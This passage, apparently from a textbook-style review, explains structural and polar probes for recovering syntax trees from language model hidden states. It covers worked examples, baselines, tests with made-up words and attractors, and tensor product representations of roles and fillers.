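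(1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |,

and training looks for the single matrix B that makes the total loss over all training sentences as small as possible. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have more pairs of words, from dominating.

The matrix B has k rows, where k is the number of dimensions in the transformed vectors. Even a linear probe can have many parameters. If the states have 1,024 entries and B is square, the probe has 1,048,576 parameters, about as many as there are words in the training portion of the Penn Treebank. With k = 64, it has 65,536.

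The probe predicts a distance between every pair of words in a new sentence. An algorithm then finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the *undirected unlabeled attachment score* (UUAS), the percentage of the annotators' links that appear in the predicted tree.

This tree doesn't show which of two linked words depends on the other. For that, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. This probe has its own matrix B and predicts depth as the squared length ‖Bh_i‖². The shallower of two linked words is the head, and the word with the smallest predicted depth is the root.

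### A worked example

In "cats near big dogs sleep", the root is "sleep" and its subject is "cats". "Dogs" depends on "cats", and both "near" and "big" depend on "dogs". This analysis follows Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme designed to work across languages.

```
sleep
└── cats
    └── dogs
        ├── near
        └── big
```

Counting links gives the tree distances:

| | cats | near | big | dogs | sleep |
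|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| near | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| big | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| sleep | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that a probe predicts these distances instead:

| | cats | near | big | dogs | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| near | 1.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| big | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
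| dogs | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| sleep | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0 |

Kruskal's algorithm goes through the pairs from the shortest distance to the longest and adds each link unless it would close a loop:

1. Add big–dogs (0.8).
2. Add near–dogs (0.9).
3. Add cats–dogs (1.1).
4. Add dogs–sleep (1.2). Four links now connect all five words, so the tree is complete. The next pair, cats–sleep (1.4), would have closed a loop through "dogs".

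*Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the other common choice, Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and keeps adding the shortest link between a connected word and a new one. The two algorithms produce the same tree unless some distances are equal.

Three of the four predicted links are correct, so the score is 75%. The wrong link joins "sleep" to the nearby "dogs" instead of "cats". Linking each word to the next would score 25%, since only the link between "big" and "dogs" is correct.

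The errors in the ten distances add up to 3.1. The loss counts each pair twice, so it is 6.2/25 = 0.248. If every predicted distance were 0.31 too short, the loss would be the same, but the tree would be perfect because the distances would be in the right order. Researchers therefore usually also report a rank correlation, which measures how well the predicted distances from each word preserve the order of the true ones.

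### Why the distances are squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones and left the reason as an open question. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, answered it with a short proof. Put the root at zero, and give each link a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. The vector for every other word is then its head's vector plus one step of length 1 in the direction of the link between them. For the example sentence, this gives

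- sleep = (0, 0, 0, 0)
- cats = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- dogs = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- near = (1, 1, 1, 0)
- big = (1, 1, 0, 1)

The path from "sleep" to "near" has three steps at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the tree distance. The difference between "near" and "big" is (0, 0, 1, −1), and its squared length of 2 also equals the tree distance. The same construction works for any tree, and a sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions. The construction also fits the depth probe, because the squared lengths of the five vectors are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, which are the depths of the words.

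Plain distances between word vectors can't always match the distances in a syntax tree. Suppose "dogs" has three neighbours in the tree, "cats", "near" and "big". Each should be 1 away from "dogs" and 2 away from the other two. If "cats" and "near" are 2 apart and both are 1 away from "dogs", then "dogs" must lie halfway between them. It must also lie halfway between "cats" and "big", which puts "near" and "big" at the same point when they should be 2 apart.

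A network wouldn't have to reserve a direction for each link in advance. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so adding a random step for each dependent gives roughly the right squared distances. This makes the code easy to build, but doesn't show that BERT builds it. The ideal squared length of a link is 1, but when Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to BERT, the average ranged from about 1.2 for adverbial clauses to 2.5 for passive auxiliaries. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. Alternatively, the probe may just fit some relations badly.

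### What the first experiments found

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and two sizes of BERT on news text from the Penn Treebank. They also ran the method on baselines that should contain information useful to a parser but no parse:

| What supplies the distances | Links found (%) | Rank correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
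| Averages of those vectors, with nearer words weighted more | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 of 24 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Nearly half of the syntactic links in English news text join neighbouring words, so the chain does quite well without using any syntax. The untrained layer does better still, although Hewitt and Manning found that most of its trees were chains with simple deviations. The best BERT result is 82.5%, which is 22.7 points above the untrained layer. That difference is a better guide to what training contributes than the 82.5% alone, but it's imperfect because the untrained layer is recurrent, like ELMo, and gets trained input vectors.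 An untrained BERT would have been a closer match.

Increasing the probe's dimension k beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain in any of the three models. For the construction with one direction per link, 64 dimensions are enough to represent any tree of up to 65 words.

More recent figures are lower, but they come from different text and annotation. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trained 13 structural probes on a UD collection of English web text. At their best layers, the probes recovered 56% to 67% of the links, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.76. Scores rose from the input to a plateau in the middle layers and fell moderately towards the output.

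The average score also hides large differences between grammatical relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored each relation separately in five models. The probes did best on relations with a small, fixed set of words, such as passive auxiliaries and set phrases. They did worst on links between clauses, such as the adverbial clause in "the dogs slept because the cat left". Frequency doesn't explain this, since adverbial clauses are about as common as passive auxiliaries.

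Two factors predicted most of the variation: the distance between the linked words in the sentence, and the diversity of the relation's heads, measured by how spread out their word vectors are. Relations with more diverse heads were harder to recover. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that it is harder for a transformer's attention to point from a dependent to its head if the possible heads lie in many directions. They take the result as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax, because the diversity of verbs shouldn't matter if a model represented "subject of" the same way for every verb.

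### Reading the type of a link from its angle

Even a perfect structural probe can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". The depth probe doesn't help, because both nouns have depth 1. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues proposed that the missing information lies in the direction from one word's vector to the other's.

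Their *polar probe* learns one matrix B with two objectives. One is the structural probe's loss. The other takes the difference vectors of linked words, s = h_i − h_j, and compares them two at a time:

average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − 1)² if the two links have the same type, and of cos(Bs, Bs′)² if they don't.

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Training therefore pushes all subject links into one direction and all object links into another at right angles to it. The total loss is the structural loss plus ten times this one.

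Once trained, the probe averages the links of each type into a prototype. For a new link, it picks the prototype whose cosine with the link is largest in absolute value, and the sign of that cosine identifies the head. Suppose the subject prototype is [1, 0], the object prototype is [0, 1], and both point from the dependent to the head. If "cats chase dogs" places "chase" at [0, 0], "cats" at [−1, 0] and "dogs" at [0, −1], then "chase" minus "cats" is [1, 0], so "cats" is the subject. In "dogs chase cats", the vectors for the two nouns would be swapped. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 2 in both sentences, and only the directions of the links differ.

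Diego-Simón and colleagues tested BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral. They scored each method by the probability that two links of the same type have a higher cosine similarity than two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, the raw hidden states 80%, and a polar probe trained on a randomly initialised model 50%, which is chance. The high score for the raw states is a reason to interpret these results with caution. Diego-Simón and colleagues think it probably arises because words with the same part of speech cluster together, so the difference between a verb and a noun points in a typical direction whatever the relation between them.

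The stricter score counts a link only if its direction and label are also correct. On this score, layer 16 was best in all three models, with 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 and 60.6% for Mistral. The polar probe found no more links than the structural probe, but it also labeled them. It worked best with about 128 dimensions.

The two objectives can't both be met exactly. In "big black dogs", both adjectives have the same relation to "dogs". If the two links have the same direction and length, "big" and "black" end up at the same point, at distance 0 instead of 2. The construction with one direction per link avoids this by keeping the links at right angles, whereas the polar probe is trained to give links of the same type the same direction. Real probes have to compromise, though this seems to do little harm. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that the polar probe's accuracy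 fell more slowly than the structural probe's as subject and verb moved further apart.

### Non-linear variants

A linear map followed by a squared distance is only one way to compare two states. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the distance with ones based on *kernels*, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors without adding parameters to the probe. Their best kernel was the radial basis function, which gives the squared distance

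2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²).

In experiments with multilingual BERT, this kernel raised the share of links found in each of the six languages, for example from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. No other kernel helped consistently. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and note that the kernel's formula resembles the one for attention weights.

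That conclusion doesn't follow from the improvement. The new distance always rises when ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² rises, so for any B it puts word pairs in the same order. The minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so the linear probe with the same B would find the same tree as the non-linear probe. The gain must come from training, which arrives at a different B. As White and colleagues note, the new distance levels off below 2, however far apart the words are in the tree, so training concentrates on pairs of close words. This helps the probe find links but not rank long distances, and its rank correlation was the best of the tested variants in only two of the six languages.

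*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses hyperbolic space instead. The volume of a hyperbolic ball grows exponentially with its radius, just as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows exponentially with its depth, so the lower branches have more room. The probe maps each state linearly to 64 dimensions, moves the result into a hyperbolic ball, applies a second matrix there and measures squared hyperbolic distances. For layer 16 of BERT-large, the share of links found rose from 81.7% to 85.9%, with larger gains for long sentences and long links. On ELMo's input vectors the share fell slightly, from 26.8% to 25.8%, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the probe hasn't simply become a better parser. However, their main comparison leaves out the untrained recurrent layer, the strongest baseline from 2019.

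The motivation for hyperbolic space is weaker than it looks. Plain distances in ordinary space have trouble representing trees, but squared distances can fit every tree exactly, as the construction above shows. Hyperbolic space does improve results for these models, but that can't be because ordinary space is unable to represent the tree.

Control tasks don't show which of these probes is too powerful because, as White and colleagues point out, they work word by word and don't apply to whole trees. Researchers have to rely on comparisons with untrained or context-free vectors instead.

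### Text from an artificial grammar

Zhao and colleagues ruled out help from word meanings by training BERT-like models on sentences from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules, each with a probability, for replacing symbols with other symbols or words. The grammar came from the Penn Treebank, but each word depends only on its category, so a noun's meaning has no influence on the verb. Generating the sentences this way also determines the true parse of each one.

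For this kind of text, the *inside-outside algorithm* computes how likely any stretch of words is to form a phrase. The inside probability of a symbol A over words i to j is the probability that A expands into exactly those words. It comes from shorter stretches:

inside(A, i, j) = Σ over rules A → B C and split points k of P(A → B C) × inside(B, i, k) × inside(C, k+1, j).

The outside probability is the probability of everything else in the sentence, given that A covers words i to j. The product of the inside and outside probabilities is the probability that the grammar generates the sentence with that phrase in it. Suppose a sentence is always a noun followed by a verb phrase, a verb phrase is always "chase" plus a noun, and each noun is "cats" or "dogs" with probability 1/2. In "cats chase dogs", the verb phrase "chase dogs" has an inside probability of 1/2, and the rest of the sentence,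 "cats", gives an outside probability of 1/2. Their product, 1/4, equals the probability of the whole sentence, so the phrase is certain. In an ambiguous sentence, competing phrases each account for only part of the sentence's probability, and a further step picks the tree whose phrases have the highest combined score.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm. Each early layer computes inside probabilities for stretches one word longer than the layer before, and later layers compute the outside probabilities. For the full English grammar and a 25-word sentence, this would need about 1,600 attention heads per layer and 80,000-entry states, while BERT-base has 12 heads per layer and 768-entry states. An approximation that keeps only the most frequent symbols uses 15 heads and scores 71.3 on F1, which combines the share of true phrases it finds with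 the share of its phrases that are correct. The exact algorithm scores 78.8. Even the approximation needs about two layers per word.

They also proved that the algorithm gives the best possible predictions of masked words, the task BERT is trained on. Training therefore favors models that compute something like it, although the proof doesn't rule out other computations that predict equally well.

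The trained models contained parse information. With a 12-layer model, a linear probe scored an F1 of 71.3 on new artificial sentences and a probe with a hidden layer scored 73.7, while the exact algorithm scored 81.6. Probes on the input vectors instead of the contextual states all scored below 41. When Zhao and colleagues trained the linear probe on artificial sentences and tested it on real ones, it scored 64.3. Since neither the model nor the probe was trained on real text, word meanings can't explain this result.

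A second set of probes predicted the algorithm's phrase probabilities directly. For two-word stretches, the linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with the true values, and those of the probe with a hidden layer at 0.93. For ten-word stretches, the correlations fell to 0.51 and 0.77. These results are compatible with the model running the inside-outside algorithm but don't establish that it does, because any good estimate of which words form phrases will correlate with the algorithm's output.

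The control scores favour the linear probe for parse trees. At layer 6, the probe with a hidden layer was 1.2 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but 4.5 points more accurate on random labels, so its selectivity was 3.3 points lower, at 16.2. On input vectors, its selectivity was −24.5.

### The annotation scheme is part of the result

In natural text, unlike in sentences generated by an artificial grammar, the correct parse depends on the annotation scheme. Under Stanford Dependencies, which Hewitt and Manning used, "near" in the worked example depends on "cats", and "dogs" depends on "near". The correct links are then cats–sleep, cats–near, near–dogs and big–dogs. The tree that scored 75% under UD now scores 50%, although the hidden states and predicted distances are the same.

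Hewitt and Manning argue that such choices matter less when probing for distances than when probing for heads, because the states can encode a different head for a phrase than the annotators chose and still encode roughly the same overall structure. The example partly supports this. The link near–dogs is correct under both schemes, but "cats" links to a different word of the phrase in each.

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) extended the structural probe to directed trees and compared UD with SUD, a variant that makes function words such as prepositions the heads of their phrases, in BERT and ELMo models for 13 languages. UD fitted better overall, and overwhelmingly so in Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted somewhat better in Basque, and neither was clearly better in Finnish, Korean or Turkish. The difference in fit correlated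 strongly with the difference in height between the two kinds of tree. UD did better in languages with many function words, where SUD trees are much taller. The models may have organised their states more like UD, or shallower trees may be easier for this kind of probe to fit.

A good score therefore shows that one linear map, the same for every sentence, can make the distances between word vectors approximate the distances in trees drawn under a particular scheme. This is a stronger finding than decoding single labels, because the map has to get every pair of words roughly right. But it shows only that the distances can be decoded, not that the model uses them. The probe learned the scheme from annotated trees, so it can't discover a structure that the annotators didn't have in mind, and the hidden states could fit several schemes at once.

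## Telling syntax apart from word meaning and word order

A structural probe can recover most of a sentence's tree without relying on syntax. This is possible because, in ordinary text, words that depend on each other usually stand close together, and their meanings often suggest the relation, as with "people", "eat" and "soup". Training rewards the probe for predicting the right distances in the tree, whatever information in the hidden states it uses.

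The sentence "a mouse by the cat moves" shows how far closeness alone can get. Suppose a rule attaches every article and preposition to the next noun, and then links each noun or verb to the next noun or verb. The tree on the left is correct under UD, and the one on the right comes from the rule:

```
Syntax                  Closeness

moves                   moves
└── mouse               └── cat
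    ├── a                   ├── by
    └── cat                 ├── the
        ├── by              └── mouse
        └── the                 └── a
```

The trees share four of their five links, so the rule scores 80%, about the same as BERT-base on news text. But the link it gets wrong connects the verb to its subject, and is arguably the most important. A rule this crude would probably do worse on longer sentences.

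Word order is part of English grammar. It is the only difference between "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A fair test therefore has to keep the word order and determine whether the probe's success comes from grammar or only from how close the words are to each other.

### Sentences with made-up words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless, so that the probes could not rely on word meaning. They named these sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which has phrases like "the slithy toves".

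Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) started with made-up words that look like English and used hand-written rules to add regular endings. This gave 1,361 different words, or 2,377 if a word is counted once for each grammatical form it fits. They took the test sentences from a Universal Dependencies collection of English web text and randomly replaced words with made-up words of the same grammatical form, such as a plural noun for a plural noun. Words without a match, including articles and prepositions, stayed as they were. For example, "the dogs are chasing cats" might become "the blicks are sproving dremps". The syntax tree doesn't change, so a probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

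Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 (an OpenAI model that generates text) and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). They trained two probes on ordinary sentences only. The first was the structural probe, which they scored by rank correlation. The second, the *perceptron probe*, also computes distances between words, but it is trained to produce the correct spanning tree instead of the correct distances. They scored it by the share of links it found.

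They compared these results with several baselines. Two used vectors without context, one taking each model's own input vectors and the other taking fastText vectors with BERT's position vectors attached. Two others did not depend on which words the sentence contained. One was the chain that links each word to the next, and the other was a *majority tree* for each sentence length, made of the links between positions that were most common in the training data.

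All three models did worse on the made-up words with both probes. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by 15.4 points on average, but every model still beat the baselines, and BERT was 20.4 points ahead of the fastText vectors. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the chain's 0.584.

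BERT thus lost 53% of its lead over the majority tree. The majority tree scores the same on both versions, so BERT's own rank correlation fell by only 0.041. The percentage is large because the majority tree already scored so well that BERT's lead was small.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that existing probes use word meaning, so nobody should cite the scores as evidence about syntax alone. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the fall in scores may reflect a weakness of the probes. They say that a fair assessment of the models would also need probes trained on sentences without helpful word meanings, but they didn't have enough made-up words to train them.

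They add that even near-perfect scores on made-up words wouldn't show a deep grasp of syntax, because the task is so simplified. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the edges have no directions or labels, and some of these trees are much more common than others. With directions and UD's 36 labels, there are 5 × 125 × 36⁴ possible trees, just over a billion.

### Missing syntax or unfamiliar words

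The comparison assumes that a model processes "blicks" as well as it processes "dogs". This is doubtful, since made-up words don't appear in its training text. The model's vocabulary is also unlikely to include them, so the tokenizer will usually split them into fragments. For split words, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the hidden state of the first fragment. GPT-2 doesn't attend to later tokens, so this state can't include information about the word's ending, which is the main clue to its grammatical form. This may partly explain why GPT-2 did worst.

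Two experiments would help decide between the explanations. The first trains the probe on sentences with made-up words and tests it on sentences with other made-up words. If it scores well, the states contain the tree, and the original probe was relying on cues from familiar words. The second tests the original probe on nonsense sentences built from real words, like "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". If the score holds up there but falls for made-up words, the unfamiliar words caused the drop. If it falls equally for both, the probe depends on words that make sense together.

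Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) come close to the second experiment in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*. They replaced words in UD collections for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, using rules that kept the sentences grammatical and gave each verb the kinds of dependents it needs. Probes scored lower on these sentences for both text-generating and masked-word models, but kept most of their performance. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning.

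The probe kept most of its performance, but this is weak evidence that it detects syntax, because a baseline that simply links each word to the next loses no performance when the words change. A better measure is how much of the probe's lead over such baselines remains. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a similar result for phrases. Contextual models still represented constituency in nonsensical sentences, and different sets of neurons captured syntactic and semantic information.

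Researchers can also check whether unfamiliar words are the problem by seeing which parts of a model respond to them. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Mennell and Mueller (2025) gave six models ten examples of right and wrong sentences and asked them to judge whether another was right. Some sentences followed ordinary grammar, while others followed a rule that no human language is thought to have, such as always inserting "doesn't" at position 5. They then swapped every word for a made-up one and repeated the experiments.

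The neurons that most influenced judgments of ordinary English grammar overlapped strongly with those that mattered most when the words were made up. Disabling the neurons for ordinary English also lowered accuracy on the made-up version. This suggests that models process unfamiliar words with many of the same mechanisms, which weakens the objection to Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's test.

But this task also has a shortcut. Every ungrammatical English sentence in the ordinary-grammar condition is a correct sentence with its last two words swapped, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model can detect these without a syntax tree by checking whether the last word is an article. The made-up versions replace words one for one, so checking for a single made-up word at the end still works. The overlap could therefore come from neurons that respond to how a sentence ends.

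### Distance and depth

Replacing words doesn't remove the help from closeness, because the new words stand where the old ones did. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* addresses this with 80,000 sentences that a small grammar generated from a shared vocabulary. The sentences are of four types:

| Type | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adverb filler | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance between subject and verb, with no extra noun |
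| Prepositional phrase | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance, plus nouns that could be mistaken for the subject |
| Centre-embedded | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth and distance |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, while each subject stays close to its verb |

The researchers trained structural and polar probes on ordinary web text, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral. The generated sentences used for testing each have one to three levels of nesting, except for the simple sentences with adverbs. In most of the tests on generated sentences, the researchers looked only at the link between subject and verb.

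Adverbs between a subject and its verb don't change which noun is the subject or add another noun. Yet a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered the probes' accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence of a *nearness bias*, a tendency to link words because they are close together.

Depth also lowered accuracy. In the centre-embedded example, "fox" and "protects" are the innermost pair and always adjacent. More nesting makes them deeper without moving them apart, but accuracy on the pair still fell. The raw hidden states did as well as the trained probes on this pair, probably because the two words are adjacent.

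In a centre-embedded sentence, the more deeply embedded a subject and its verb are, the closer together they are. In the example, "mouse" is nine words away from "moves", "cat" five from "chases" and "fox" one from "protects". The probes did best on the deepest pair, so distance outweighed depth. In right-branching sentences, where the distance stays the same, accuracy declined with depth overall but was higher for the first and last clauses than for those in the middle.

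The same pattern appeared in ordinary web text. Accuracy fell as distance and depth increased, and a classifier trained to predict which links the polar probe would find relied mainly on these two properties.

Vigneaux and colleagues found the same decline in probe accuracy with distance in five models, steep over the first few words and then nearly flat. One exception in BERT-base was the relation between a verb and a clause that serves as its object, as in "I think he needs cookies". Accuracy on these links hardly changed with distance, even though they cover the widest range of distances. So the probes don't simply link nearby words.

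Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on text with the words of each sentence in random order, and recovered none of their main results. Some of the relations that had been easiest to find, such as set phrases, became harder to find. They suggest that models learn these more formulaic relations by recognising short sequences of words.

### Nouns next to the verb

Linguists call a noun that competes with the true subject an *attractor*. In "a mouse by the cat moves", the attractor is "cat", which is right next to the verb. People also make attraction errors, such as writing "the key to the cabinets are" instead of "is".

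*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that one such noun was enough to mislead the polar probe. The probe often linked the verb to both nouns and lost the link between the preposition and its noun. In the example, it might produce the links a–mouse, by–mouse, the–cat, cat–moves and mouse–moves. This tree is wrong, but the accuracy measure would count it as a success because it contains the correct subject–verb link. The researchers therefore also counted how often the verb was linked to the subject, the attractor, both or neither. They found more wrong parses than correct ones. BERT-large, which can attend in both directions, was somewhat less vulnerable.

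The probe made more errors when the attractor had the same number as the subject, as in "a mouse by the cat moves", than when the verb form ruled the attractor out, as in "a mouse by the cats moves". A probe that relied only on closeness would do equally well on both, so this one must also be picking up grammatical number. It also made more errors when the verb had the wrong form, as in "a mouse by the cat move". People are also more prone to attraction errors in ungrammatical sentences, but the paper calls the resemblance superficial, since a simple prepositional phrase rarely causes people to misread a sentence.

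The probes' bias may have come from their training data, in which most links join neighbouring words. The paper also considers that the models may encode syntax in a non-linear way that a linear probe distorts, or may not encode the tree faithfully. Its results can't distinguish these explanations. Training the probes on sentences with many long links would be a good test of the first.

### Surprising words and the remaining lead

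The same researchers tested whether probes do worse on words that the model didn't expect. A word's *surprisal* is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the word based on the preceding ones. Surprisal had little or no effect on probe accuracy in ordinary text. In sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the verb's surprisal and fell slightly with the subject's. The researchers infer that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to sentences with long or deep links.

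The Jabberwocky results are compatible with the surprisal result because the two experiments measure different things. In "the dogs chase philosophers", "philosophers" is unexpected, but it is common in the training text and its vector is that of a plural noun. The probe can't get this information from a made-up word. The surprisal result shows that the probes don't need predictable words, but they may still rely on the model having learned those words in training.

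Despite the bias toward nearby words, the probes found links far more accurately than the untrained hidden states or a baseline that used only word distance and random noise. This is the paper's best evidence that the probes recover something beyond closeness. But the probes did no better than the untrained states on links at a depth of ten in ordinary text.

### Fragility under small changes of wording

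In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, which first appeared in 2022, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) gave an early warning that probes depend on particular words. They replaced up to three words per sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and used a parser to pick the replacements that changed the syntax tree least. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and two older sets of word vectors that ignore context, GloVe and Word2Vec, on six English corpora.

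The share of links found fell by 11 to 28 points with two replacements, depending on the model and layer, and by more than half with up to three. The context-free vectors were about as fragile as BERT and RoBERTa. The rank correlation fell by less than 0.01, which La Malfa and colleagues take as a reason to distrust that measure.

These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. For each sentence, La Malfa and colleagues kept the worst result from several altered versions. Their probes were neural networks with around ten million parameters, large enough to memorise words easily. Some replacements also broke the grammar, as when "Drs. Ali work wonders" became "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders", which has no verb.

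A probe on Word2Vec's context-free vectors can use only the identity of the words, so changing the words is bound to lower its performance. The performance of the probes on BERT fell similarly, which suggests that they too had learned a lot about particular words. This doesn't show that BERT's states lack trees, because a different probe might find them.

### Sentences on which the explanations disagree

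A test sentence helps distinguish syntax from a shortcut only if the two predict different links. Suppose that in 90 out of 100 ordinary sentences the subject is the noun nearest to the verb. A probe that always picks the nearest noun scores 90%. So does a probe that identifies subjects by syntax but gets one sentence in ten wrong. Scoring the other ten sentences separately reveals the difference, because the nearest-noun probe gets none of them right and the syntactic probe gets about nine.

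A *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in one respect, can separate the explanations. Swapping the nouns in "a mouse by the cat squeaks" leaves the structure alone but changes which noun is the subject. The verb matters too. "Moves" fits both animals, while "squeaks" strongly suggests the mouse and so lets the test detect a reliance on word meaning. The table shows which noun each explanation links to the verb:

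| Sentence | Syntax | Nearest noun | Word meaning | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse by the cat squeaks | mouse | cat | mouse | mouse |
| A cat by the mouse squeaks | cat | mouse | mouse | cat |
| The fox thinks that a cat by the mouse squeaks | cat | mouse | mouse | fox |

A probe that succeeds on both of the first two rows must switch its answer from "mouse" to "cat", which rules out closeness and word meaning as explanations. But a probe that always links the verb to the first noun would also succeed on both. The third sentence separates syntax from this rule, because syntax is the only explanation in the table that predicts "cat" there.

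In general, a tester should list the plausible shortcuts, work out what each predicts, and choose sentences where the correct parse differs from all of those predictions. The score should then cover only the link where they differ, because an average over the whole tree can hide an error there. In the example at the start of this section, a rule got 80% of the links right but the subject wrong. The nouns must also match in number, because otherwise the verb's ending can rule out the attractor.

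Success on sentences with attractors is easier to interpret than failure. If a probe trained on ordinary text fails, it may have learned to favour nearby words even though the states contain the right tree. Retraining it on sentences with attractors can settle this, but the probe can then learn the shortcut of skipping any noun after "by". The retrained probe therefore has to be tested on a construction that was missing from its training data, such as the relative clause in "a cat that the mouse fears squeaks".

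## Roles and fillers: whether a state records who did what to whom

A probe that picks the right subject in all of these sentences shows that the hidden states contain enough information to identify it, but not what form that information takes. A state could pair each word with its position in the string, pair it with a grammatical role, or have no separable parts. To test for separable parts, researchers need a specific proposal for how a vector could solve the binding problem of recording which filler ("cats") occupies which role (subject).

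### The tensor product representation

Smolensky (1990) represents each filler as a vector f and each role as a vector r, and binds them with the *tensor product* f ⊗ r. This is a grid containing every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The sum of these grids over a sentence's filler–role pairs, Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i, represents the whole sentence.

Take the earlier vectors cats = [1, 0] and dogs = [3, 1], and let subject = [1, 1] and object = [0, 1]. Leaving out the verb for the moment, the two sentences get these codes:

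```
cats ⊗ subject     dogs ⊗ object     "cats chase dogs"
    1  1        +      0  3       =       1  4
    0  0               0  1               0  1

dogs ⊗ subject     cats ⊗ object     "dogs chase cats"
    3  3        +      0  1       =       3  4
    1  1               0  0               1  1
```

The right-hand column is [4, 1] in both codes, the sum of the two noun vectors. The left-hand column differs, so the code as a whole distinguishes the sentences.

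*Unbinding* recovers a filler from the code by multiplying the grid by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with every other role. For the subject, u = [1, 0] picks out the left-hand column, which is [1, 0], or "cats", in the first sentence and [3, 1], or "dogs", in the second. For the object, u = [−1, 1] subtracts the left-hand column from the right-hand one, which gives "dogs" for the first sentence and "cats" for the second.

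Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions there can be at most two such vectors, which is why the example leaves out the verb. If the verb role were [1, 2], the sum of the subject and object roles, and "chase" were [0, 2], then unbinding the subject of "cats chase dogs" would give [1, 2], a mixture of "cats" and "chase".

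The entries of a hidden state need not line up with such a grid. McCoy and colleagues therefore flatten the grid into a list, apply a linear map W and add a vector b, which gives the predicted state W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b. The map can shrink, stretch and rotate the code. They count a network as using a tensor product representation if its states fit this formula for some choice of filler vectors, role vectors, W and b.

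The formula restricts the possible states. Suppose the filler vector for "owls" lies halfway between those for "cats" and "dogs". Then the vector for owls-as-subject must lie halfway between cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject, and the same must hold for the three as objects. If a network had an unrelated vector for every pairing of a word with a role, knowing the subject vectors would not help predict the object vectors.

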